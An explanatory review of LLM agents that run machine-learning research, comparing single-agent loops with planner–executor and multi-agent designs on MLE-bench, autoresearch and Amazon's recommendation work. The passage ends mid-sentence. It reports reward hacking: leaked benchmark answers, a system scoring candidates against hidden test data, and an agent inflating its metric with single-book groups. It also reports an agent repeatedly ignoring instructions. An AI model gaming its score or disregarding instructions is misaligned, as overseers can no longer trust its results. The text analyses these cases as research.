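# LLM agents for open-ended machine-learning research: planner–executor designs compared with single-agent loops

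## What these agents do, and how their work is scored

A machine-learning research agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) runs experiments on other machine-learning models. It writes training code, runs it, reads the results and chooses what to try next. Some builders use a single agent, which repeats these steps in a loop until its time runs out. Others divide the job between one agent that chooses the next experiment and another that writes and runs the code. Researchers have built many systems of both kinds, but it is less clear whether dividing the job is worthwhile.

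An agent here means a language model that acts through tools over many steps, with each step depending on the result of the last. Typical tools open a file, edit it or run a command. An ordinary program, called the scaffold or harness, calls the model and sets the prompts, tools, memory, budget and order of work. The model is called the backbone. A builder can replace either one and keep the other, so a high score may be due more to a strong backbone than to the scaffold's design.

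The tasks are open-ended in that nobody knows the best solution in advance. Ordinary coding benchmarks check a program against tests or reference outputs. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that a machine-learning solution has no such check, because its quality is measured on unseen data and can be estimated only by running the training code. Other tasks ask the agent to answer a question, such as whether a training trick that helps a small model still helps a larger one. For both kinds of task, each attempt takes minutes to hours of computing. An agent with 24 hours and half-hour training runs gets at most 48 attempts if it runs them one after another, so its choice of what to try matters a good deal.

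### The ReAct loop

Most of these systems build on a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced for language models in general. At each step, the model uses its context, the text of all its actions and observations so far, to choose an action from the set *A* that its environment accepts. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. Text chosen from *L*, called a thought, does not affect the environment. The scaffold adds it to the context, and the next action can draw on it.

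Here is an invented example. The task is to recognise five leaf diseases in photographs, and the score is accuracy.

| Reasoning | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the data is unknown. | List the files and print part of the label table. | 5,000 photographs; one disease is rare. |
| A small pretrained network makes a cheap first attempt. A fifth of the photographs can serve to measure it. | Write a training script and run it. | An error: the graphics processor ran out of memory. |
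| The photographs are too large. | Shrink them from 512 to 224 pixels a side and run again. | After 35 minutes, accuracy of 0.871 on the 1,000 held-back photographs, but only 40% on the rare disease. |
| Training includes too few examples of the rare disease. | Give those examples more weight and run again. | 0.884 overall, 52% on the rare disease. |
| Shrinking may have blurred the small spots that mark this disease. | Return to 512 pixels, with fewer photographs in memory at once. | (and so on) |

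The last row depends on a detail from the third row, and that detail is still in the context because a single agent did all the work.

Yao and colleagues tested the loop on question answering and simple games. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several Wikipedia passages, it answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for actions without reasoning and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. On the fact-checking set FEVER, it scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. The gains were modest, and they reported a common failure in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not move on. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed that interleaving helps at all, since GPT models did better on the household game ALFWorld with prompts that did not interleave reasoning and action. That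 criticism concerns where the reasoning goes. It does not apply to the feature that experimental work depends on, which is that the model gets the result of one action before choosing the next.

Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, built one of the first research agents on this pattern, along with a benchmark, MLAgentBench, to test it. The 15 tasks ranged from improving an image classifier to training a language model on about 10 million words. At every step the language model had to fill in fixed fields: a reflection, a research plan, a check on which results it had confirmed, a thought, and then the action. The full history would not fit in the context, so the scaffold added a summary of each step to a research log and put the relevant parts into the next prompt, with several recent steps in full. Although this was a single-agent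 design, it delegated part of some actions to a second language-model call. To edit a script, for instance, the agent wrote a short instruction and a separate call made the edit.

*MLAgentBench* counted a run as a success if it beat the starting program by more than 10%. With GPT-4, the agent succeeded almost 90% of the time on one well-known dataset and never on the language-model task. The final version (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) reported 13 tasks and a best average success rate of 37.5%, with Claude 3 Opus. These results are too old to be a guide to current models. The finding about the research log is more relevant today. On the easier tasks, the agent did better with the log switched off, and Huang and colleagues suspected that the log distracted it and encouraged needlessly complex changes.

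### Three jobs, and what crosses between them

The agent in the leaf example proposed ideas, executed experiments, and revised its candidate set, which is the ideas or programs kept so far, with their scores, from which the next attempt starts. In a planner–executor decomposition, separate agents with separate contexts propose ideas and execute experiments. The planner decides which experiment to try and describes it. The executor turns the description into code, runs it and reports the results. The candidate set can be revised by the planner, another agent, or a fixed rule in the scaffold, as in AIDE, which keeps a tree of programs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes agents ranging from those that keep one candidate and replace it each round to those that keep many branches and merge them.

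In a planner–executor design, two agents share the work in the leaf example. The planner tells the executor to train a small pretrained network, hold back a fifth of the photographs, and report accuracy for each disease. The executor writes a script, which runs out of memory, so it shrinks the photographs and runs the script again. It returns an overall score of 0.871 and 40% accuracy on the rare disease. The planner then asks for more weight on the rare examples, and the overall score rises to 0.884.

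The planner sends the executor a description of each experiment, and the executor sends back a report. The planner doesn't see the code, the error message or the decision to shrink the photographs unless the report mentions them. If the report leaves out the shrinking, the planner has no reason to suspect blurred spots and may spend the next several hours trying different networks. However, after two experiments the planner's context holds perhaps a page of text, while the single agent's also holds scripts, training logs and error messages.

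That short context is the first argument for splitting. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran the agent from MLAgentBench on data-science competitions, and it often filled its context by opening files thousands of lines long. An executor can read such files in its own context, which is discarded when it finishes. Splitting also lets one planner run several executors in parallel if there are enough processors. A builder can require the planner to list six different ideas before anything runs, whereas a single loop tends to keep adjusting whatever it tried first. Finally, each job can use a different model. In one configuration of *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, OpenAI's o1 generated ideas from chains of related papers and GPT-4o implemented them, on the reasoning that the stronger model would produce more creative ideas.

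The main argument against splitting the work between a planner and an executor is that every hand-off is another chance to lose information, as happened with the detail about the photographs. Li and Chen compared how 35 research agents represent their ideas and found none that kept a change, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them in one record. Most keep the new version of the idea and discard the prompt that held the reasons. Single agents lose information this way too, and Li and Chen did not measure how the loss affects scores.

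Errors can also compound. If each hand-off has a 95% chance of conveying the intended message, and nothing later corrects a mistake, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real systems do correct some mistakes. A worse error occurs when the executor builds something other than what the planner described without reporting the change, because the score is then treated as evidence about an idea that nobody tested.

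Splitting work among agents can raise or lower the total cost of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text), so the net effect has to be measured case by case. Critics also object that splitting adds tokens, because each new agent has to read the task and files afresh, and the agents have to write descriptions and reports for each other. But splitting also shortens the context that a model rereads at every step, which weakens the objection. If each step adds *k* tokens, a loop of *N* steps reads roughly *kN*²/2 tokens in total. Spreading the same steps evenly over *m* separate contexts reduces the total to about *kN*²/(2*m*), before counting the hand-offs. The saving in cost is smaller than this suggests, because providers discount text that a model has read before.

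### MLE-bench

The most common benchmark for these systems has been MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues built at OpenAI. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. They started from 5,673 completed competitions and screened 586 of them by hand. They rated 22 of the final 75 as low in complexity, 38 as medium and 15 as high. Low complexity means that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Those 22 competitions also make up MLE-bench Lite, which is cheaper to run.

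Kaggle often keeps its test answers private. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data, usually holding back a tenth as a hidden test set and giving the agent the rest. In the standard setup, the agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor to produce a file of predictions. It can check whether the file is valid as often as it likes, but the check doesn't return a score. To measure its progress, the agent has to set aside some of its training data and calculate a validation score on it. The test score, on the hidden data, comes only at the end.

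The grader then places the test score on the competition's original human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams:

| | Under 100 teams | 100–249 | 250–999 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | top 40% | top 40% | top 100 | top 10% |
| Silver | top 20% | top 20% | top 50 | top 5% |
| Gold | top 10% | top 10 | top 10, plus 1 per 500 extra teams | top 10, plus 1 per 500 extra teams |

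The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. The best setup in the 2024 paper, o1-preview with AIDE, scored 16.9%, or 34.1% when a competition counted as won if any of eight attempts earned a medal. These two kinds of figure aren't comparable, which matters when reading later papers. An agent that wins a medal in 30% of its runs has about a 66% chance of winning at least one medal in three independent runs, though its ability is the same. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports both the medal rate per run and whether any of three runs earned a medal, and labels the second as descriptive only.

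MLE-bench covers only part of research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that its tasks come with clear problem statements, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas in real research, researchers often have to produce these themselves.

### Why the best validation score misleads

A limitation of the eight-attempt figure is that it uses the hidden test data to identify which of the eight attempts earned a medal. An agent has to choose among them by validation score, which is noisy.

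In the leaf example, suppose the agent writes 100 equally good programs with independent errors, each with a true accuracy of 0.88, and measures them on 1,000 held-back photographs. Chance alone moves each measured accuracy by about 0.01 (the standard error, √(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000)). The highest of 100 such measurements is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the selected program will score about 0.906 on these photographs and then 0.88 on the test. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates the agent compares. With only ten programs, the highest score would be about 0.896.

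The noise can also lead an agent to choose the wrong program. If one program is truly better than another by 0.01, the worse one will still score higher about a quarter of the time. Both calculations somewhat overstate the problem, because programs measured on the same photographs tend to share their errors. Still, the step from 0.871 to 0.884 in the trace is not much larger than the noise, and an agent that bases its next ten attempts on such a step may be relying on luck. A planner with many executors makes this problem worse, which weakens the case for splitting the work, because it produces more candidates that could score well by chance.

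Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o with AIDE run for 100 hours per competition and graded its current best attempt every hour. The share of competitions with a medal rose over the whole run to 11.8%, compared with 8.7% for the standard 24-hour runs. At some points it fell because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning program with one that only looked better. In some competitions, a medal-winning score is very close to the median. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository lists three in the Lite set where the top and median human scores are nearly the same.

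### The paused leaderboard

OpenAI also kept a public leaderboard for MLE-bench. Jin and colleagues report that the best medal rate on the benchmark rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. The leaderboard no longer takes new entries, and *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) dates the notice saying so to 24 April 2026. That submission was filed in May to put its result on record. The result comes from a single run, and the submission's list of 22 competitions omits one from the Lite set, where the grader gave no medal, and includes one from outside the set.

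Fairness was one reason for the pause. Some systems search the web while they work, and Jin and colleagues note that such a search can return the winning write-up for the competition the agent is attempting. Others carry knowledge bases drawn from competition sites. A separate dispute concerned the hidden test data. In February 2026 hundredwz (2026), in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, submitted scores for a system that evolves a population of programs. Another user, AtrixTang, objected that the published code graded every candidate against the hidden answers and used the results to guide the search. An agent that does this avoids the selection problem because it doesn't have to rely on validation scores. OpenAI listed the entry at 62.7%, with a tick in the "Known Leakage" column. The top entry, at 77.8%, has the same tick.

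Some of the tasks are faulty too. In at least four competitions, the files given to the agent leak the answers or something close to them. This encourages reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task does not permit. OpenAI put off the repairs to avoid invalidating existing entries, and planned to fix the tasks in a second version and replace the leaderboard. In the meantime, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) includes repairs for four faulty tasks, three of which have leaks.

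Researchers still use the benchmark even though its leaderboard is no longer active, but they now use it in different ways. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives agents 12 hours on the Lite set and reports the average share of human entrants they beat, which can't be compared with a medal rate. *Praxist* (2026) runs every system it compares on the same pool of hardware and excludes the public entries.

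The second practice, a matched comparison, is much better for judging how to organise the work because it holds the backbone and budget equal and varies only the organisation. Rows on the old leaderboard differ in backbone and running time as well as scaffold, so a gap between two of them cannot be credited to a division of labour. Even a comparison with equal budgets can mislead, because some scaffolds use less of the budget than others. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 24 hours in three scaffolds and got medal rates of 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose OpenHands and 0.8% with the MLAgentBench agent. Some of that gap arose because the two weaker scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until it reached its limit on time or attempts.

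## One agent or a team on the same training script: autoresearch

A matched comparison is easier to run on a smaller task than MLE-bench. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), in which a single agent tries to improve the training script of a small language model. Other researchers have since run the same loop with several agents.

Three files matter. The first prepares the data and measures the trained model, and the agent may not change it. The second is the training script, which contains the model, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it. The third is a text file of instructions, which a human writes. The loop runs as follows:

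1. The agent edits the training script.
2. The script trains a new model for five minutes on one graphics processor, not counting start-up time.
3. The evaluation code measures the model on text held back from training.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next round from it. If not, it goes back to the previous script.

The candidate set is therefore a single program. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The fixed five-minute training time makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, but it also favors networks that train quickly. On a slow processor, a small network gets through more text in that time and may beat a larger one that would win with longer training. For the same reason, results from different machines aren't comparable.

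The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb, and lower is better. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. For a validation text of *B* bytes, made up of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on,

val_bpb = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A byte takes eight bits to store, so a model that scores 1.0 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair between models with different vocabularies. A model whose tokens average four bytes and cost four bits each scores 1.0. So does a model whose tokens average five bytes and cost five bits each, although it looks worse per token.

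Karpathy left an agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. The same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster, which is good evidence that at least some of them were real improvements, since luck on one small model would not carry over to another.

Karpathy wanted the next version to resemble a research community rather than a single PhD student, and he had already tried this on a small scale with eight agents, each with a processor. According to a blog post, *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, he tried both independent researchers and a chief scientist who delegated to juniors, which is close to a planner–executor design. The agents were good at implementing well-described ideas but poor at coming up with their own. One agent reported that a wider network lowers validation loss,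 a result that means little if the wider network also gets more computing. The post gives no scores for the two arrangements. If its diagnosis is right, adding executors would help little without a better planner.

### Three ways to organise the loop

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of autoresearch: a single agent, three parallel workers with a coordinator, and three specialists who edit one script in turn. The agents used GLM-4.6v and GLM-4.7, models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. All training ran on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card much slower than the H100 that Karpathy used. The time limit was 300 seconds in one set of runs and 600 in another. The paper's pseudocode applies this limit to the whole search, but 50 rounds of training can't fit into five minutes, so the limit must apply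 to each training job.

All three versions share some rules. Agents edit in a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the code, so a half-finished edit can't damage the main script. Each patch an agent submits contains its motivation, a summary of the idea, and pairs of text blocks, each pair giving text to find in the script and its replacement. The scaffold rejects patches that break this format. A preflight check then compiles the patched script, which catches syntax errors before training starts but misses errors that appear only when the script runs, such as two layers of incompatible sizes. A shared memory file records which ideas helped and which failed, and the agents read it before they propose anything.

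Separate worktrees seem to be worth the extra effort. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) tested them on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers. A single agent scored 57.2% and a team with separate worktrees scored 63.3%. A team whose agents shared one workspace and were told not to interfere with each other scored 55.5%, lower than the single agent. On Commit0-Lite, a set of software projects with a clear file structure, a single agent scored 53.1%, a team with a shared workspace 56.1%, and a team with separate worktrees 59.1%.

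In the single-agent version, the agent proposes one patch, trains the model, and keeps or discards the change. With parallel workers, each round has four steps:

1. Each worker takes a fresh copy of the best script so far, reads the shared memory and writes a patch.
2. Every patch that passes preflight gets a training job. The scaffold sets aside those that beat the best score so far and records the rest as failures.
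3. If two or more patches beat that score, the coordinator combines them into one merged script, which goes through preflight and training in turn.
4. The candidate with the lowest val_bpb becomes the new best script. The merged version wins only if it beats every patch that went into it.

The merged script needs its own training run because gains from separate changes don't always add up. If one worker halves the batch size (the amount of text used for each update of the weights) and another doubles the learning rate (the size of each update), each change may help alone, but together they may make training unstable. Two patches can also rewrite the same line, and the coordinator then has to choose between them.

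The relay works differently, because the agents confer before anything runs:

1. The scaffold creates one worktree for three specialists: one in architecture, one in the optimizer and its schedule, and one in efficiency and memory use.
2. They edit the script one after another, for six turns in all. Each specialist sees the current code and the earlier specialists' motivations and summaries.
3. The finished script goes through preflight and training.
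4. If it fails at either stage, an engineer agent reads the error log and attempts a cautious repair that preserves what the specialists intended. If the repair fails, the round ends without a score.
5. If val_bpb has fallen, all the edits stay. Otherwise the scaffold discards them all.

Shen and colleagues fixed the order of turns because free conversation among the agents could sharply raise the crash rate.

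Neither team is strictly a planner–executor design. Each parallel worker both chooses an idea and codes it, and the coordinator acts only after the results are in. In the relay, every specialist writes code. The experiment therefore tests two other ways to use additional agents, making more attempts at once and deliberating more before each attempt.

### Seven improvements against three

In the 300-second runs, the parallel workers made seven improvements over 50 rounds and the relay made three. The single agent improved at first and then levelled off, but Shen and colleagues don't report how many improvements it made.

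The workers' improvements had little variety. Round after round, they narrowed the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, from 4 times the model's width to 0.75 times. This may well be sensible on a slow card with a five-minute limit. But several of the seven improvements were probably stages of this one change, which a bolder agent could have made in a single edit, so counting improvements favours agents that work in small steps.

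The relay combined several changes in a single patch. One patch rearranged which layers attend to short and long stretches of text, altered the learning-rate schedule, and changed the size of an embedding table. Shen and colleagues conclude that discussion before training leads to a broader exploration of possible designs. A simpler explanation is that specialists in different areas all edit the script before it runs, so most rounds will change several things whether or not the discussion was any good. Combining edits also means that a harmful one can survive alongside a helpful one without anyone learning which was which.

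The relay's scripts broke more often, which fits the argument that errors compound at hand-offs. One specialist's edit could leave out an import or create layers of incompatible sizes, and the risk grew with each turn. The parallel workers had the lowest rates of preflight failures and crashes, while the single agent failed often. This difference is puzzling because a worker does much the same job as the single agent, under the same rules. Part of the explanation may be that a parallel round is lost only if all three workers fail. If a third of all patches fail, the single agent loses a third of its rounds, but the parallel workers lose only one in 27.

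### Equal rounds are not equal compute

Shen and colleagues recommend parallel workers for broad, shallow searches and specialist teams for complex changes when more computing time is available. The seven-to-three result supports this less strongly than it appears to, because one design does much more training per round than another.

| | Single agent | Parallel workers | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
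| Model calls per round | 1 | 3, plus 1 to merge | 6, plus 1 to repair |
| Training jobs per round | 1 | 3, plus 1 for a merged script | 1, plus reruns after a crash |
| Most training jobs in 50 rounds | 50 | 157 | 50, plus reruns |
| Improvements at 300 seconds | no count given | 7 | 3 |

The figure of 157 is the workers' 150 jobs plus a maximum of seven merges. The coordinator merges only when two patches beat the best score in the same round, and every such round ends in an improvement, so seven improvements mean at most seven merges. If every patch trained, the workers improved the score in about 4.5 of every 100 jobs and the relay in 6 of every 100, which puts the relay slightly ahead on this measure.

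Shen and colleagues describe the workers as training simultaneously, but on one graphics card the jobs must either wait their turn or slow each other down. If they waited, the 157 jobs took about 13 hours, while the single agent's 50 took about four. In 13 hours, the single agent could also have run 157 experiments, each able to build on the last. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether it would still have levelled off. With three cards, the parallel design would have a real advantage because it could run three experiments in the time of one. The builders of the Agentic Scientist, another research system, tested the number of workers separately.

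Shen and colleagues attribute the relay's slow start to its discussions, which leave less time for training. That would explain a gap at equal hours but not at equal rounds, where discussion time doesn't count. A likelier reason is that the workers had three chances per round to find an improvement.

The designs differ in other ways too. The relay had a second memory file, which recorded which collaborations had worked, and an engineer to repair its crashes. The coordinator and the engineer ran on GLM-4.7, while the workers and specialists ran on GLM-4.6v, so both teams had access to a model that the single agent apparently lacked. The study covers one task and one family of models, whereas FML-bench tests autoresearch on a range of research problems.

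### How many of the improvements were luck

Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so each result seems to rest on a single run. The two designs also produced only ten improvements between them, and ten tosses of a fair coin split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time.

The rule for keeping changes adds to the problem. Training the same script with different random starting weights gives different scores, so if a loop runs each script only once, a better score may be due to luck. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured this noise on a version of autoresearch for Apple computers and found that repeated runs of the same script had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. Halving the model's depth setting improved the score by about nine times that amount, and halving the batch by about three times. Gains that large were easy to see, but a gain of 0.01 would be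 hard to distinguish from noise. The measurement comes from one small desktop machine, so the noise on an RTX 3090 may well be different.

Luck alone could produce several apparent improvements. Suppose every change is useless and each score is an independent noisy reading. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the starting score, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 50 rounds with one training job each, the expected number of apparent improvements is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/51, or about 3.5. With three workers per round, it is 3/4 + 3/7 + … + 3/151, or about 4.1. Luck probably produced fewer than this, because real changes often make a model worse and some scripts crash. Still, three improvements are not by themselves evidence that the relay found anything. Retraining each apparent winner with a new seed would expose many of the false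 ones, but would require one more job each time.

Later work on autoresearch has used better controls. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) compares single frontier models with Fugu-Ultra, a system that directs several strong models. Each used the same scaffold, the same compute per experiment and three seeds. Fugu-Ultra had a better average score than any single model, but the gain could come from the variety of models it uses rather than from how it divides the work.

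*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) holds the model constant within each task and fixes the total budget, which is the control missing from Shen and colleagues' study. It covers 13 tasks with repeated runs. One baseline uses the whole budget on a single run, and another divides it equally among four independent runs and keeps the best. The method interrupts a single agent after a third and again after two-thirds of the budget. Each time, four branches start from the agent's files with empty contexts, each uses about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues alone. The two rounds use about half the budget, so the gains from branching have to make up for the time the single agent loses.

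### Why three workers had one idea

The three parallel workers spent much of their time on one layer, although an obvious reason to add agents is to get more kinds of ideas. Their proposals were similar, probably because they all started from the same script, read the same memory and ran on the same model.

In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) observe that long-running single agents such as autoresearch also tend to settle on one broad approach and then make small edits to it. They suspect this happens because the agent's context keeps growing and it has access to only one version of the program. Shen and colleagues' parallel design still has the second problem, because every worker edits the current best script. In SwarmResearch, a "shepherd" agent with an overview of the whole search directs a population of search agents that each have their own context. This is much closer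 to a planner with executors than Shen and colleagues' design is.

A team of agents can still search too narrowly. In *Agora* (2026), 13 agents shared their work through Git for nearly 12 days while trying to build a language model from parts of existing ones. After the agents had searched narrowly for five days, the researchers added displays showing where the search was concentrated and which branches had been neglected, and prompted eight of the agents to read these first. Within a day, agents had begun to explore a new kind of edit. The study had no comparison group, so they might have moved on anyway. But the result suggests that agents need to know what remains untried, and that adding more agents doesn't give them this information.

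If independent attempts have average quality *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and quality follows a bell curve, the best of three averages about *μ* + 0.85*σ*. A relay that produces one script per round must therefore raise the average by 0.85*σ* to match three independent workers. Discussion can easily achieve that if attempts vary little, but more attempts are the better choice if they vary a lot. Discussion and parallel attempts can also be combined. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that several teams working in parallel beat both one large team and the same number of agents working independently, though this was based on only 10 or 11 team runs per task.

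### Twelve weeks at Amazon

In all these experiments, a failed attempt wastes a few minutes. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's use of the loop on its book recommendations, where a failure could waste most of a day. Over twelve weeks, Amazon ran more than 220 experiments on two systems.

The first system learns an embedding for each book, a list of numbers that places similar books close together. The score, Recall@6, measures how often a book's six nearest neighbours include the customer's next purchase. Each experiment on this system took 9 to 19 hours on several processors and cost hundreds of dollars. The second system sorts books into a hierarchy of groups. Its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes on one processor, at about 1/760 of the cost. A single agent ran them, and a human revised its instructions between runs.

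Chandran and colleagues used three agents for the expensive system. A researcher, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a complete training script. A code fixer, running on the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, corrects the script before it runs. A critic, also on Opus, is called only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. It suggests a different direction in two to five sentences and leaves the code to the researcher, so it acts as a kind of occasional planner.

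The code fixer replaced an earlier reviewer that described bugs for the researcher to correct. The reviewer had returned malformed messages 14 times in a row, and the researcher had put the same forbidden file operation back into the script six times. The code fixer rewrites the script itself, so the researcher no longer has to interpret a description. In its first use it corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have run an eight-processor job on a single processor for more than ten hours.

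Such a check is worthwhile only when failures are expensive. If it prevents one failure in every ten experiments, it saves an average of $30 per experiment when each costs $300, but only 20 cents when each costs $2. Chandran and colleagues let bad changes run in the cheap system and then reversed them.

Four engineer-weeks of manual tuning had brought Recall@6 to 3.79%. The researcher agent alone reached 4.17% and stalled. Adding the code fixer raised recall to 5.48%, and adding the critic raised it to 6.90%. The critic once advised that the problem was how the system represented its input, and recall rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments.

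Chandran and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that the gains came from the added agents and not just from more experiments. They added the agents one at a time during a single campaign, so each stage could build on what the earlier ones had found, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The 6.90% is the peak across 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the manual result. The bug fixes are better evidence of the code fixer's value than the rise in scores is, because anyone can check what each bug would have done.

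The most surprising result came during an experiment on something else, when the researcher agent proposed creating embeddings from text alone for books with no purchase history. This increased coverage of the catalogue by a factor of 5.8, although nobody had set that as a goal. The agent could find the gap in coverage because its instructions included statistics about the data.

The agent was much worse at remembering failures. On the cheap system, it tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, despite instructions not to. In one run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluation timed out, until a human stepped in. The agent also found that it could raise its main score by creating ever finer groups, many containing a single book. Humans had to add a limit and another measure to stop this reward hacking, and in 15 runs the agent never met all three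 resulting targets at once. The best score came after a human decided to combine data on customers' behaviour with the content of the books.

All these scores come from historical data. Amazon had begun pilots with real customers, but Chandran and colleagues had no results from them yet.

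## Searching over programs: AIDE, AIRA and AIRA_2

Autoresearch keeps a single program and discards every attempt that fails to beat it. AIDE, which Weco AI released in April 2024, keeps every program it has written and each one's score. A fixed rule in the scaffold, rather than the language model, picks the program to work on next. The model receives one program at a time and either repairs it or changes one thing about it.

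Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat the job as an optimisation problem. If *S* is the set of possible programs and *h*(*s*) is the validation score of program *s*, the agent is looking for

*s*\* = arg max *h*(*s*), over all *s* in *S*.

Each program's score depends only on the program, not on how the agent arrived at it, so a few lines of ordinary code can compare programs and plan the next step. In a ReAct loop, each choice depends on the whole history of actions and results, which only a language model can read.

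### How AIDE grows its tree

AIDE stores its programs as a tree. Each node is a complete Python script, and each branch leads from a script to a new version of it. Three operators, each with its own prompt, make new nodes:

- **Draft** asks the model for a short plan and a script written from scratch.
- **Debug** gives the model a script that crashed, with the error message, and asks for a repair that keeps the same approach.
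- **Improve** gives the model a working script and asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that any difference in score can be credited to that change.

The prompt also contains a short description of the data and a summary of earlier attempts with their scores. It doesn't include the full logs, so it grows much more slowly than the context of a ReAct loop.

To choose the next step, the scaffold goes through three rules in order:

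1. If the tree has fewer than the required number of drafts, write another.
2. If a script is broken and still has repair attempts left, debug it.
3. Otherwise, improve the working script with the best validation score.

Here is an invented run on the leaf photographs, with three drafts and at most two repairs in a row:

| Step | Rule | What the model does | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
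| 1 | 1 | Drafts A, a small pretrained network | 0.871 |
| 2 | 1 | Drafts B, a large pretrained network | crash |
| 3 | 1 | Drafts C, decision trees on colour measurements | 0.790 |
| 4 | 2 | Debugs B, giving B1 | crash |
| 5 | 2 | Debugs B1, giving B2 | 0.868 |
| 6 | 3 | Improves A by giving the rare disease more weight, giving A1 | 0.884 |
| 7 | 3 | Improves A1 by training longer, giving A2 | 0.881 |
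| 8 | 3 | Improves A1 by adding rotated photographs, giving A3 | 0.889 |

At step 8 the scaffold goes back to A1, because A2 scored lower. It will never go back to B2, because the best score in the tree can only rise and B2 is already below it. The scaffold abandoned the large network at step 6 over a score difference of 0.003, which is well within the noise on 1,000 photographs. It won't return to that network even if two more changes would have raised its score to 0.92.

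Jiang and colleagues blame AIDE's greedy policy, which always works on the current best candidate, for some of its results on RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from the evaluation group METR. With o1-preview, AIDE was ahead of the human experts at six hours because it could run many more experiments, but the humans later caught up. On a task to speed up a kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor), AIDE found a faster solution than any of nine experts did in 64 hours. It did worse on large codebases and wherever a single improvement took several steps of interaction. On one of those tasks, it kept making small patches and never tried a new strategy.

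### The 2024 comparison with general-purpose agents

AIDE became well known through MLE-bench, where GPT-4o won more medals with it than with OpenHands or the ReAct-style agent from MLAgentBench. Two other measures from Chan and colleagues help to explain the gap:

| GPT-4o in | Valid submission | Above the human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
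| MLAgentBench agent | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

AIDE, OpenHands and the MLAgentBench agent produced valid submissions at fairly similar rates, so most of the gap in their medal rates comes from the quality of their predictions. About 16% of AIDE's valid submissions won a medal, compared with 8% for OpenHands and 2% for the MLAgentBench agent.

AIDE's higher medal rate is weak evidence for tree search itself. AIDE was built for Kaggle competitions, and the other two scaffolds often stopped early. A plain loop that kept prompting the model for improvements might have closed much of the gap, but nobody tested one. The choice of model mattered about as much as the scaffold. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview inside AIDE roughly doubled the medal rate, and so did replacing OpenHands with AIDE.

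The models in that comparison are long out of date, but AIDE is still in use. Ko, Wang and colleagues describe it in *MLE-World* (2026) as the base of most later agents for this kind of work. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), AIDE won medals in 13 of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions. OpenEvolve, an evolutionary system, won medals in 14, and the paper's own MLEvolver in 16.

### AIRA: the search policy and the operators

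AIDE combines a search policy, which picks the program to work on, with a set of operators, which turn that program into a new one. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately to see which limited the scores. Their AIRA agents, developed at Meta, used three search policies.

AIDE uses the greedy policy. The evolutionary policy keeps a fixed-size population of programs and picks parents with probability proportional to their scores. It then either improves one parent or combines two (crossover), and the new programs replace the lowest-scoring ones.

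Monte Carlo tree search starts at the root of the tree and moves down one level at a time. At each node *u*, it goes to the child *v* with the highest value of

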